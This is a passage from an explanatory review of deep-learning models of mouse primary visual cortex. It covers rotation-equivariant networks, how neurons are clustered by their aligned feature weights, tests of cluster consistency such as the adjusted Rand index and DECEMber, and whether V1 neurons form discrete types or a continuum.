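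$$W^{(r)}_{j,a}(u) = W_{j,\,a-r}(R^{-r}u),$$

where $R$ is a rotation by 45 degrees and $a-r$ wraps around at 8. This is the rule for moving a function again, now applied to both the position and the angle of the input.

Both steps are needed to produce a rotated copy of a unit. For example, suppose a detector of long horizontal lines adds up the responses of the horizontal-line map just to the left and right of its centre. Its copy at 90 degrees should add up the responses of the vertical-line map just above and below the centre. If we rotate the filters but leave them on their old maps, the resulting unit responds to two short horizontal lines, one above the other. If we only reassign the maps, it responds to two vertical lines side by side.

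To rotate filters without interpolating between pixels, Ecker and colleagues write each filter as a weighted sum of two-dimensional Hermite functions, a set of smooth patterns with rings and lobes. A rotated Hermite function is also a weighted sum of functions from the set, so the network can rotate a filter by recalculating its weights. A filter 13 pixels wide needs 91 weights instead of 169. Ecker and colleagues also draw the filters at twice the final resolution and average blocks of four pixels, which reduces aliasing.

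The equivariance was not quite exact in their main experiments because batch normalisation, which rescales each map during training, treated the eight copies separately. They repeated some of the experiments with this corrected and found no difference in predictive performance.

The third layer works like the second and gives 16 features at eight angles. Each neuron therefore has 128 feature weights, which we can arrange in a table with 16 rows and eight columns. Rotating a neuron's function moves every row of its table by the same number of columns. It also rotates and shifts the neuron's mask.

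### Sixteen features for 6,005 neurons

Ecker and colleagues recorded from one mouse with two-photon imaging, which measures a fluorescent signal that increases when a neuron is active. They did not select neurons for their responses to images. The mouse saw 5,400 photographs once each and another 100, the test set, twenty times each. For each neuron, they correlated its predicted response with its average response over the repeats, then averaged the correlations over neurons.

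| Model | Test correlation |
|---|---|
| Rotation-equivariant, 16 features at 8 angles | 0.47 |
| Same, for neurons withheld while fitting the core | 0.46 |
| Same, with readout weights forced to be positive | 0.43 |
| Same, without the sparsity penalty on feature weights | 0.27 |
| Ordinary network, 128 maps per layer | 0.42 |
| Ordinary network, 128 maps, then 256 in the last layer | 0.41 |
| Ordinary network, 32 or 64 maps per layer | 0.39 |

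The five best fits of each model varied by about 0.01 or less, so the advantage of 0.47 over 0.42 is unlikely to be luck. An ordinary network with 128 maps per layer could in principle have learned eight rotated copies of each filter, but it did not have enough data to learn each copy separately. The result is good evidence that the same kinds of features occur at many angles in mouse V1, though it does not show that any particular pair of neurons are copies.

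Ecker and colleagues obtained the 0.46 by fitting the core to 80 per cent of the neurons, freezing it, and then training only the readouts of the remaining 20 per cent. The features therefore suit neurons that were not used to learn them. However, the withheld neurons came from the same mouse, and Ecker and colleagues left other animals for later work.

Removing the sparsity penalty reduced the correlation to 0.27, which Ecker and colleagues take as support for sparse feature weights. But a model with no penalty on its 128 weights per neuron can easily overfit noisy responses to 5,400 images. A control with a penalty that shrinks weights without favouring zeros would have separated the two explanations. *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex* (Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer models that replace the mask with a single position predict responses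 substantially better, and that the leading ones use a weak penalty or none. Accurate prediction therefore does not depend on sparse weights in general, and the drop to 0.27 is probably due in large part to the masked readout.

The signs of the weights are better evidence that the features are meaningful. For 11 of the 16 features, over 90 per cent of the non-zero weights had the same sign. If the features were arbitrary coordinates, we would expect each to have about as many positive weights as negative ones. The choice of sign is itself arbitrary, because reversing a feature and all its weights doesn't change the predictions. Most neurons used between one and four features, and for 63 per cent of them the strongest feature accounted for more than half of the summed squared weights.

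To see what the features were, Ecker and colleagues grouped the neurons by their strongest feature. For the 16 neurons in each group that relied most heavily on that feature, leaving out neurons that the model predicted poorly, they computed preferred images at a fixed overall contrast. Images within a group showed similar patterns at different angles. They describe four groups as typical Gabor filters, the textbook pattern for V1. Another six had a prominent centre with a contrasting surround, often a crescent on one side.

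These images come from the model, so they depend on its accuracy, and they show only the peak of each neuron's function. Ecker and colleagues tried between 8 and 48 features and chose 16 because more features brought only small improvements. They explicitly say they are not claiming that V1 has 16 types of neuron.

### What a sum over angles hides

Grouping neurons by their strongest feature requires one number per feature, but each feature has eight weights, one for each angle. Ecker and colleagues square the eight weights and add them up so that the result does not depend on the neuron's preferred angle. But the sum discards information about the neuron's function.

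Take two features, A and B, whose patterns repeat after half a turn, so that four angles are enough. A might be a single line and B a patch of fine stripes. Each neuron then has a table of 2 × 4 weights:

| Neuron | Feature | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
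| 3 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 combines a line with stripes parallel to it, and neuron 2 combines a line with stripes at right angles to it. If an image activates A at 0° and B at 0° by one unit each, the weighted sum is 2 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2. If the stripes are then turned by 90° while the line stays in place, the sums are 1 and 2. Rotating the whole image cannot turn one neuron's function into the other's. Neuron 3, however, is a copy of neuron 1 rotated by 45°. Summing the squares gives all three neurons the same description, (1, 1).

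Summing the squared weights removes other differences too. A neuron with a weight of 0.5 on feature A at all four angles has a sum of squares of $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, the same as a neuron with a weight of 1 on A at only one angle. The first neuron may respond almost equally at all four angles, while the second is sharply tuned to one. Squaring also removes the sign, so a neuron excited by B looks the same as one inhibited by it.

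### Aligning the weights

In *Rotation-Invariant Clustering of Neuronal Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*, Ustyuzhaninov, Cadena and colleagues (2020) group neurons by all their feature weights, ignoring only differences in preferred angle. They use all the weights because the feature maps in these models generally don't correspond directly to groups of neurons, so a neuron's strongest feature is a poor guide to its group.

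The idea is to slide each neuron's table along the angle axis until the tables match as well as possible. As Turishcheva and colleagues describe the method, it chooses the shifts that minimise the summed distances between all pairs of neurons:

$$\min_{s_1,\dots,s_N}\; \sum_{m<n} \big\lVert S^{s_m} w_m - S^{s_n} w_n \big\rVert.$$

Here $w_n$ is the full table of neuron $n$, and $S$ moves every row one angle step to the right, with the last column wrapping around to the first. All rows of a neuron must move together, because if we shifted A and B separately, we could always bring both to 0° and would again lose the angle between them.

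In the example, keep neuron 1 fixed and try all four shifts of the other two. The squared distances from neuron 1 are:

| Shift | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuron 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Shifting neuron 3 by 135° moves it from 45° to 180°, which is the same as 0° for these patterns, and its table then matches neuron 1's exactly. No shift brings the distance between neuron 2's table and neuron 1's below 2, because at best one of neuron 2's two features lines up and the other stays a quarter turn away.

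With thousands of neurons and eight possible shifts each, there are too many combinations to try. If we use squared distances, a simple alternative is to average all the tables, shift each neuron's table to whichever of the eight positions is closest to the average, and repeat. The summed squared distance between all pairs cannot increase between rounds, because it equals $N$ times the summed squared distance from the average. The procedure can still stop at a solution that is not the best, so it helps to run it from several starting points.

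Shifting by whole steps also leaves an error for angles that fall between the steps. A neuron that prefers 22.5° may have weights of 0.5 at both 0° and 45°, and no shift turns these into a single weight of 1. The smallest squared distance is 0.5 for each feature, a quarter of that between neurons 1 and 2, even though the two functions may be the same apart from rotation. Interpolating between neighbouring columns can reduce the error.

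The method deliberately treats mirror-image neurons as different. Suppose one neuron combines A at 0° with B at 45°, and another combines A at 0° with B at 135°. If both features look the same in a mirror, the two neurons are mirror images, but no rotation makes their tables equal. Someone who considers reflection irrelevant to a neuron's function would have to add reflection to the group and also compare each table with its reflected version.

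Once the tables are aligned, an ordinary clustering method can group them. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues applied this to 6,000 mouse V1 neurons and computed preferred stimuli for the resulting clusters.

### Bar codes from a digital twin

Ustyuzhaninov, Burg and colleagues used the same architecture and alignment in a larger study, *Digital twin reveals combinatorial code of non-linear computations* (preprint, February 2022). They recorded more than 45,000 excitatory neurons in V1 of seven mice viewing photographs, then fitted one model to 13,047 of them, taking up to 2,000 from each mouse. A *digital twin* is a model fitted to recorded neurons, which researchers then probe instead of the neurons themselves.

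The correlation between predictions and responses to single presentations was 0.42. Ecker and colleagues reported 0.47, but they averaged the responses over 20 repeats, which removed much of the noise, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Each neuron's bar code is its list of 128 feature weights after alignment. Researchers call such a list a *functional embedding*. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues describe the bar code as independent of receptive field position and preferred angle, so two neurons get the same bar code if a constant shift and rotation of all images makes their responses identical. Such neurons belong to the same family by definition, but the fitted weights do not guarantee that their bar codes match. Turishcheva and colleagues point out that the core probably contains redundant features. If two features are nearly identical, one neuron may use the first while another neuron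 in its family uses the second, and their bar codes will differ even though their responses match after the shift and rotation.

The bar codes formed a continuum with around 30 dense regions. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues call these regions modes and do not consider them discrete cell types. To simplify the analysis, they divided the neurons into 50 clusters with *k*-means, a method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and then moves each centre to the average of its items. They chose 50 to balance keeping the number of clusters small against keeping the neurons within each cluster similar.

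#### One image for a whole cluster

If the members of a cluster are copies, one pattern should be the preferred stimulus of all of them once we move it to each neuron's position and angle. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues searched for such a pattern by maximising the average predicted response,

$$\max_x\; \max_{\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_m}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(g_i x),$$

where $g_i$ rotates the image by $\varphi_i$ and shifts it to the receptive field of neuron $i$. For exact copies, the shared pattern should drive each neuron as strongly as its own preferred image does.

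The shared patterns drove neurons to about 60 per cent of the level reached with the image optimised for each neuron alone. This is probably both because the clusters contain related but inexact copies and because the shared pattern is not as good as it could be. The search for a shared pattern allowed only sums of Hermite functions, while each neuron's own image could be anything. When Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues used Gabor patches for both the cluster and the single neuron, the shared patch reached 87 per cent of the level of the individual one. This comparison is fairer, but we learn little from it about neurons that respond poorly to Gabor patches.

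#### Which properties go together

Researchers can use a digital twin to run experiments on every neuron that would take far too long in an animal. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues varied the angle, size, contrast and phase (the position of the stripes within the patch) of Gabor patches and calculated the responses. To measure surround suppression, in which a larger patch reduces the response, they divided the drop in response between the best size and the largest size by the response at the best size. A neuron with a response of 10 at its best size and 6 at the largest has a suppression index of 0.4. They measured cross-orientation inhibition similarly, by laying a second patch over the first at right angles.

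Neurons within most clusters had similar properties. All 50 clusters differed significantly from the whole population in at least one property, and 15 differed in every property tested. For random clusters, each count was at most one. The clusters came from responses to photographs, so the similar responses to artificial patterns within clusters are some evidence that the bar codes generalize beyond the images used to fit them. However, the same model produced both the bar codes and the responses, so the two are not independent.

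Most surprisingly, phase invariance, surround suppression and cross-orientation inhibition were not correlated among clusters that responded well to Gabor patches. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues classified each property as high or low and found clusters with all eight combinations. They call this a combinatorial code, because a neuron's level of one property is a poor guide to its level of the others. Divisive normalization is a common explanation for both surround suppression and cross-orientation inhibition, so at least these two might have been expected to increase together.

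They could still both come from normalization if a neuron's pool for the surround differs from its pool for other angles at the centre. The statistics also don't rule out weak relationships. Each cluster contributed one averaged point, and even with all 50 points a correlation has to exceed about 0.28 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A moderate correlation would also still allow all eight combinations, and would only make some of them rarer.

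The indices are not very stable either. Turishcheva and colleagues trained similar models three times from different random starting points and compared the indices of the same neurons. The disagreement, as a fraction of neurons' typical distance from the population average, was 0.78 for surround suppression and between 0.50 and 0.54 for phase invariance, orientation tuning and cross-orientation inhibition. Random errors of this size would hide correlations between single neurons. Averaging over a cluster removes much of the random error, but not errors that many of its neurons share.

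#### Checks in the animal

Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also tested the twin against real neurons. They recorded the same cells in one mouse twice, first showing it photographs to fit a model, and then Gabor patches of five sizes. Showing every neuron's ideal patch would have taken too long, so they looked for a small set that suited most neurons. With twenty patches, 75 per cent of the neurons reached at least half of their response to their best patch. In the model, such imperfect patches produced size tuning very similar to that produced by the best ones.

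The correlation between measured and predicted size tuning reached about 70 per cent of the oracle correlation, a reference level based on how well repeated responses to the same stimulus predict one another. The model did about as well on photographs. These results support the size-tuning findings and, less directly, the use of the model on artificial patterns. The experiment did not measure phase invariance or cross-orientation inhibition, so the evidence that the three properties are independent comes mainly from the model.

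*Rotation-equivariant predictive modeling reveals the functional organization of primary visual cortex*, a later workshop abstract on this work, also reports a continuum with around 30 modes, and nonlinear properties in every combination. A separate digital-twin study, which also involved Alexander Ecker, appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. According to the Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026), it found neurons in mouse visual cortex with two-part receptive fields. One part responds to a texture, and the other responds only to a precisely arranged pattern. The two parts also prefer different spatial frequencies, meaning finer or coarser detail. Experiments in mice confirmed the predicted properties. A single preferred image would not reveal this, because it cannot show which part of the pattern may vary and which must stay fixed.

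## Checking whether the groups are real

*k*-means returns as many clusters as we ask for, whether or not the neurons fall into groups. If we place 1,000 points at equal distances along a line and ask for ten clusters, we get ten clusters of about 100 points each. So we can't tell from the 50 clusters that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found in mouse V1 whether V1 contains 50 types of neuron, or any types at all.

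The usual check is to repeat the whole analysis from different random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. We can fit the model to the same recordings with a new seed, cluster the new functional embeddings and compare the two groupings. If the groups are a property of the neurons, the same neurons should end up together each time.

### Comparing two groupings

Suppose three fits each sort six neurons into two clusters:

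| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit 1 | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Fit 2 | B | B | A | A | A | A |
| Fit 3 | A | A | B | A | B | B |

The letters are arbitrary, so we cannot compare them directly. Fits 1 and 2 use opposite letters but disagree only about neuron 3. The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) avoids the problem by counting pairs of neurons. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of pairs that the first and second fit put together, $S$ the number that both put together, and $T$ the number of all pairs. Then

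$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/T}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - AB/T}.$$

The term $AB/T$ is the number of shared pairs we would expect if we randomly assigned the neurons to clusters of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

Six neurons form 15 pairs. Fit 1 puts 6 of these pairs in the same cluster, fit 2 puts 7, and 4 pairs are together in both fits. By chance they would share $6 \times 7/15 = 2.8$, so the ARI is $(4-2.8)/(6.5-2.8) \approx 0.32$. Fits 1 and 3 each put 6 pairs together but share only 2, fewer than the 2.4 expected by chance, so their ARI is about −0.11. As Turishcheva and colleagues note, the index can be negative. The ARI for fits 2 and 3 is again 0.32, and the average over the three comparisons is 0.18. With so few neurons, moving one to a different cluster lowers the ARI a lot, whereas among thousands it would hardly matter.

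The next step is to vary the number of clusters. The ARI between fits should peak at the true number of types. For example, if 400 neurons belong to four equally common and clearly distinct types, every fit with four clusters finds the types and the ARI is 1. With eight clusters, the algorithm has to split types, and if each fit halves every type at random, the ARI drops to 0.42. Too few clusters can also lower the ARI, because different fits may merge different types.

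A high ARI at one number of clusters is weaker evidence. If we ask for two clusters from the evenly spaced points on a line, every fit will cut the line near the middle, and the ARI will be close to 1 although there are no groups.

We also need to know how much of the disagreement comes from the clustering algorithm. We can check this without retraining the network by rerunning the algorithm with new seeds on the same embeddings. Turishcheva and colleagues did this with *k*-means on the embeddings from a single model and got almost the same clusters each time. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) did the same with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud. On embeddings from mouse V1, the model became extremely sensitive to the seed as the number of clusters grew.

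### How the readout changes the clusters

Turishcheva and colleagues tested how much the groups depend on the design of the model. They used recordings from V1 of seven mice and a rotation-equivariant core with 16 features at eight angles. They trained each version of the model three times, aligned the embeddings for preferred angle, sorted the neurons into 5 to 100 clusters and calculated the adjusted Rand index (ARI) for every pair of fits.

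The older *factorised* readout has a mask, feature weights and an L1 penalty on both. The newer *Gaussian* readout uses a single position, drawn from a normal distribution during training. The Gaussian readout predicts responses better, but the factorised readout gave more consistent clusters at every number of clusters tested.

Turishcheva and colleagues suspected that the L1 penalty made the difference. They added a strong penalty, equal for all neurons, to the Gaussian readout. They then plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. The plots showed much clearer groups, but prediction became about as poor as with the factorised readout, and the ARI did not improve. The penalty had forced many weights to zero, apparently a different set in each fit. Clear groups in a t-SNE plot are therefore poor evidence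 for types of neuron.

The factorised readout differs in another way. A neuron with a larger mask can produce the same response with smaller feature weights, so the penalty does not affect every neuron's feature weights equally. To imitate this, Turishcheva and colleagues gave each neuron $n$ its own penalty strength $\beta_n$ in the Gaussian readout:

$$L_1 = \gamma \sum_n \beta_n \lVert w_n \rVert_1,$$

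where $w_n$ is the neuron's list of feature weights and $\gamma$ sets the overall strength. The model learns the $\beta_n$, and a further term keeps them near 1. When this term was weak, the model simply reduced nearly all the penalties. When it was stronger, the model redistributed them between neurons. The resulting model predicted responses as well as the Gaussian readout without a penalty, and its clusters were more consistent than those of either earlier readout. Even so, Turishcheva and colleagues describe the consistency as "still not very high" in absolute terms.

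Redundant features are another likely cause of disagreement, because neurons with the same function can rely on different near-duplicates. Turishcheva and colleagues repeatedly removed the core feature that mattered least for prediction, retraining the model each time. They could remove between a third and a half of the features without harming prediction. The ARI increased in models with an L1 penalty, but not in the one without.

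More consistent clusters did not mean more consistent descriptions of single neurons. The table compares fits that differ only in their random seed. The first column of numbers is the correlation between the fits' predicted responses. The other columns show how much the fits disagree about each tuning property, again as a fraction of neurons' typical distance from the average.

| Readout | Response correlation | Phase invariance | Orientation tuning | Cross-orientation inhibition | Surround suppression |
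|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian, strong equal penalty | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Gaussian, adaptive penalty | 0.85 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The adaptive penalty gave the most consistent clusters of the four, but two fits still disagreed about a neuron's phase invariance by as much as neurons differ from the average. Strong penalties also pulled the predicted responses towards each neuron's mean, which flattened the tuning curves. A model can gain consistency by discarding real differences between neurons, so the ARI is only useful alongside measures of prediction and tuning.

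### DECEMber: building clusters into the model

A low ARI could mean that V1 has no types, or that the types exist but each fit scatters their members, for instance through redundant features. Nellen and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by pushing the model towards clusters during training. If types exist, this should help different fits find the same groups without making prediction worse.

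They call the method DECEMber, short for Deep Embedding Clustering via Expectation Maximization-based refinement. It works as follows:

1. Train the predictive model as usual for a few passes through the data.
2. Choose a number of clusters $J$ and run *k*-means on the embeddings $z_i$ to get starting centres $\mu_j$. Set the scale $\Sigma_j$ of each cluster, meaning its spread along each dimension, from the variance of its members.
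3. For each batch of images, calculate the probability $q_{ij}$ that neuron $i$ belongs to cluster $j$, given the current centres and scales.
4. Move each centre to the weighted average of the embeddings, and update the scales in a similar way.
5. Adjust the core and the embeddings by one step of gradient descent on the prediction loss plus a clustering loss. Then return to step 3 with the next batch.

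The alternation between steps 3 and 4 is called *expectation maximization*. DECEMber describes each cluster by a *t*-distribution, a bell shape with heavy tails, so that outlying neurons have less influence. The new centre is

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i q_{ij}u_{ij}z_i}{\sum_i q_{ij}u_{ij}}, \qquad u_{ij} = \frac{\nu + K}{\nu + d_{ij}^2}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of dimensions of the embedding, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance from the neuron to the centre in units of the cluster's scale. The constant $\nu$ determines how heavy the tails are, and Nellen and colleagues set it to 2.1. A distant neuron has a small $u_{ij}$, so it barely moves the centre.

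The clustering loss compares the probabilities $q_{ij}$ with a more confident version of themselves:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2/f_j}{\sum_{k} q_{ik}^2/f_k}, \qquad f_j = \sum_i q_{ij}.$$

Dividing by $f_j$ keeps large clusters from dominating. For two clusters of equal size, a neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets targets of about 0.94 and 0.06. Reducing the loss moves the neuron's embedding towards the centre of the cluster that was already more probable. A multiplier $\beta$ sets the strength of the clustering loss relative to the prediction loss.

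#### Why the simpler loss collapses

DECEMber adapts the earlier method Deep Embedding Clustering (DEC), which uses the same targets but gives every cluster a fixed scale of 1. DEC also learns the centres by gradient descent on the clustering loss, which has a useless minimum where all the centres coincide. Every neuron then belongs to each cluster with probability $1/J$. Squaring and rescaling equal probabilities leaves them equal, so $p_{ij} = q_{ij}$ and the loss is zero.

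DEC usually avoids this solution because its clusters start far enough apart. Clusters of readout weights may not, because the size of the weights depends on what is needed to predict the responses. Nellen and colleagues showed the problem with 2,500 simulated linear neurons, each with 30 weights. In 2,000 neurons all the weights were within 1/300 of 1, and in the other 500 they were within 1/120 of 1.5. The two groups are clearly distinct, but the squared distance between their centres is only $30 \times 0.5^2 = 7.5$. With a scale of 1 and DEC's setting of $\nu = 1$, a neuron exactly at the first centre therefore belongs to the first cluster with a probability of just 89 per cent. DEC's centres merged within a few iterations. DECEMber recovered both groups because it fits the scales to the data and places the centres by expectation maximization instead of moving them with the clustering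 loss.

#### A control in the retina

Before drawing conclusions from V1, Nellen and colleagues tested whether the method finds known cell types. They used retinal ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain and have well-established types. In one marmoset retina, 145 cells had labels: 78 midget-OFF-like, 40 parasol-OFF-like, 22 large-OFF and 5 ON-like. Across three seeds, DECEMber's groupings had an ARI of 0.96 with one another, higher than those of *k*-means or a Gaussian mixture model. They also matched the labels almost perfectly, even for the five ON-like cells, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured responses. In a second retina, with only two labelled types, all three methods had an ARI of 1.

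The control is good but not fully independent, because the labels came from *k*-means clustering of receptive fields and firing patterns from the same recordings, with no anatomical check. The score was also computed for four known types, so we can't tell from it whether the ARI would peak at the right number if we didn't know that number.

#### The result in mouse V1

For mouse V1, Nellen and colleagues tried 5 to 60 clusters in steps of 5, because earlier estimates of the number of excitatory types ranged from 20 to 50. DECEMber about doubled the ARI compared with fitting a Gaussian mixture model after training, without making prediction worse. But the ARI had no clear peak at any number of clusters.

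Increasing $\beta$ made the clusters look more separate in t-SNE plots, but above $\beta = 10^4$ the model's predictions started to get worse and the ARI stopped improving. At that strength, the clustering loss was apparently creating groups by removing differences between neurons that the model needed to predict their responses. Nellen and colleagues conclude that mouse V1 probably has no discrete functional types, and that its excitatory neurons form a continuum. They take the doubled ARI as evidence of local structure within this continuum, which fits the dense regions that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found among their bar codes.

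The experiment could miss families of neurons that share a function up to rotation. The mouse V1 models used an ordinary convolutional core and had no alignment step, so two neurons that are rotated copies of each other could have quite different embeddings. Sixteen functions at eight angles would make 128 groups, over twice the largest number of groups tested. Since preferred angle varies continuously, even a distinct type could appear as a ring of embeddings instead of a compact cluster. The adaptive model of Turishcheva and colleagues did align its embeddings, and its clusters were about as consistent as DECEMber's, so rotation alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. Applying DECEMber to aligned embeddings would still be a more direct test.

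### Types or a continuum

One objection to the continuum is that neurons differ in more than their responses to images. Nellen and colleagues accept this and recommend combining function with anatomy and gene expression. They point out that types of retinal neuron based on function alone are coarser than types based on several kinds of data.

Combining several measurements could separate types that overlap on each one. If two types differ by two standard deviations on one measurement, the best cut-off misclassifies 16 per cent of the cells. With four independent measurements that each separate the types equally well, the distance between the types doubles to four standard deviations and the error drops to about 2 per cent.

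But extra measurements help only if the neurons form separate groups, and some evidence suggests they don't. Nellen and colleagues cite three other studies that found no clear boundaries among neurons in mouse visual cortex, using measurements that included the cells' shape and electrical properties. However, in *Know Thyself by Knowing Others*, Arora (2025) recovered information about a neuron's identity from the activity of the population around it, and the method generalised to new animals. A network trained with labels might therefore detect differences that unsupervised clustering misses. This does not show that V1's excitatory neurons fall into discrete functional types, and for now a continuum seems to describe their responses to images better.

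The answer also depends on what counts as a type. Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2002), in *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*, proposed a definition that does not require choosing a distance between neurons. Show a stimulus $s$, record a response $r$ from an unknown cell, and ask how much the response reveals about which cell $i$ it was. This is the mutual information $I(r;i\,|\,s)$. If cells fall into a small number of classes $C$, then

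$$I(r;C\,|\,s) \approx I(r;i\,|\,s),$$

so knowing a cell's class tells us nearly as much about its responses as knowing exactly which cell it is.

Schneidman and colleagues applied this to 21 ganglion cells from a salamander retina, recorded during 100 repeats of a 20-second flicker. The whole screen changed brightness together, so the cells could not differ merely because they responded to different parts of it. By traditional criteria, 19 belonged to one type, fast OFF cells, which respond to dimming. They found at least five subclasses among the 19, though without sharp boundaries.

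They then split each cell's 100 repeats into two halves and clustered the halves as if they were separate cells. Every half's nearest neighbour was the other half of the same cell. Over 80 per cent of pairs of cells could be told apart after about three spikes on average. So even in the retina, where types are best established, cells of the same type need not be exact copies. The split is also useful elsewhere for checking how much of the difference between two neurons is noise.

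On a continuum, "canonical computation" can no longer mean one function for each type. What the neurons can still share is a set of component functions. Using the core's features $\phi_k$, we can write the response of neuron $n$ as

$$r_n(x) = \sum_k w_{kn}\,\phi_k(g_n^{-1}x),$$

where $g_n$ is the neuron's position and angle. If there were discrete types, the list of weights $w_n$ would take only a few values. On a continuum it can vary smoothly, but the $\phi_k$ remain the same for all neurons. Someone who wants to understand the area then needs to understand the components and how neurons mix them. This is still a large saving, since in the model by Ecker and colleagues most neurons used at most four of the 16 features.

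The components are not unique, however, because two fits can predict similar responses but divide the same functions into different features. Comparing two neurons by their predicted responses, after undoing the shift and rotation, is therefore safer than comparing them by their weights.

### Neurons with a second, suppressing feature

Even two neurons with the same preferred image may not be copies. Many neurons in V1 and V4 (a later visual area) of macaque monkeys fire steadily while the animal looks at a blank grey screen. Some patterns raise their firing above this baseline, and other, equally specific patterns lower it. This is called *dual-feature selectivity*, and neurons in mouse visual cortex show it too.

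Most of the evidence comes from digital twins of the recorded neurons, which predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs. For neurons with a graded response, the photographs that most suppressed a neuron resembled one another about as closely as those that most excited it. The suppressing pattern could differ from the preferred one in texture or fineness of detail, not only by the 90-degree turn that cross-orientation inhibition would suggest. Simulations of textbook V1 cells did not reproduce this. The least activating images for a simulated simple cell were shifted versions of its preferred stripes, and those for a complex cell had nothing obvious in common.

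In the recordings, the test photographs that the models predicted would activate a neuron least tended to push its firing below baseline. Few animal experiments have tested images designed to suppress a neuron, so the exact form of the suppressing features is less certain than their existence.

For example, suppose two neurons each fire at 10 spikes per second in response to a grey screen and at 30 in response to a vertical edge. A horizontal edge reduces the first neuron's rate to 2 and leaves the second at 10, while a fine texture leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to 2. Their preferred images are identical, but no rotation or shift makes their functions match. A test for copies therefore has to include images that suppress the first neuron as well as images that excite it.

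The features that suppress neurons also fit the idea of shared components. Images that strongly excite one neuron often strongly excite or suppress others in the same area, even in another monkey, so neurons may respond to a common set of features with positive and negative weights.

### Are all angles treated alike?

The search for families up to rotation assumes that preferred angle is a nuisance parameter. If V1 were exactly symmetric, with the same mix of functions at every angle, it would be impossible to infer any neuron's preferred angle from the relations between neurons. Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, found that this prediction fails.

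To see where the prediction comes from, take a family $f_g$ and a set of stimuli that stays the same as a whole when every image is rotated by $h$. For two members $g$ and $g'$, the average product of their responses is

$$C(g,g') = \operatorname{mean}_x f_g(x)\,f_{g'}(x).$$

Since the set of stimuli is symmetric, we can replace $x$ by $hx$ in the average without changing it. And since $f_{hg}(hx) = f_g(x)$ for exact copies,

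$$C(hg,hg') = \operatorname{mean}_x f_{hg}(hx)\,f_{hg'}(hx) = C(g,g').$$

The means and variances of the responses don't change either, so the correlation between two neurons depends only on the difference between their angles. Suppose neurons with the same preferred angle have a correlation of 0.3, neurons 45 degrees apart 0.1, and neurons at right angles −0.1. If we add 45 degrees to every neuron's label, the table of correlations between angles stays the same. A method that uses only correlations can therefore identify which neurons are 45 degrees apart, but not which of them prefer vertical edges. Orientations repeat after 180 degrees, so errors in its estimates of preferred angles would range from 0 to 90 degrees and average 45, the same as chance.

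Now suppose the neurons that prefer 90 degrees have a correlation of 0.5 with one another instead of 0.3. Adding 45 degrees to every label would wrongly move the 0.5 to 135 degrees, so we can now tell from the correlations which neurons prefer 90 degrees.

Lässig trained a transformer to predict preferred angles from the correlations among 512 neurons at a time, without showing it the stimulus or the responses. The neurons came from one mouse, and he tested the network on neurons it had not seen during training. Its average error was 25 degrees on measured responses and 20 degrees on a digital twin's responses. Always guessing the best fixed angle would give an error of 41 degrees. For measured responses, the network correctly judged whether a neuron's preference was closer to horizontal or vertical in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for always choosing the more common answer.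 It did little better than chance for neurons that prefer oblique angles.

The derivation leaves several possible explanations, which Lässig tried to rule out one by one:

- *Unequal numbers.* More neurons prefer some angles than others, which could give the angles away. With equal numbers from eight ranges of angle, the error on measured responses was still only 27 degrees.
- *Uneven stimuli.* A film with many horizontal and vertical edges could create the asymmetry. But different visual areas showed it at different angles, although the mouse had watched the same film. In recordings from 33 other mice, gratings that covered all angles evenly also let the network recover absolute angles, though less accurately and only when it saw neurons from several animals together.
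- *Unequal similarity.* In V1, neurons that prefer angles near 90 degrees respond more similarly to one another than neurons at other angles do. On measured responses their average correlation was 1.77 times the average for the other ranges, and 1.28 times on the twin.

In a simulation with evenly distributed angles and stimuli, a network could not recover absolute angles. The network recovered them in all 15 runs when Lässig added only the extra similarity at one angle. Sharper tuning or more neurons at the horizontal and vertical were rarely enough.

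This makes unequal similarity the most likely explanation, but the evidence rests on ruling out other explanations and on a simulation. Lässig could not remove the extra similarity from the real data without also giving the network the angles. The main result also comes from a single mouse, and the simulated neurons were much easier to decode than real ones.

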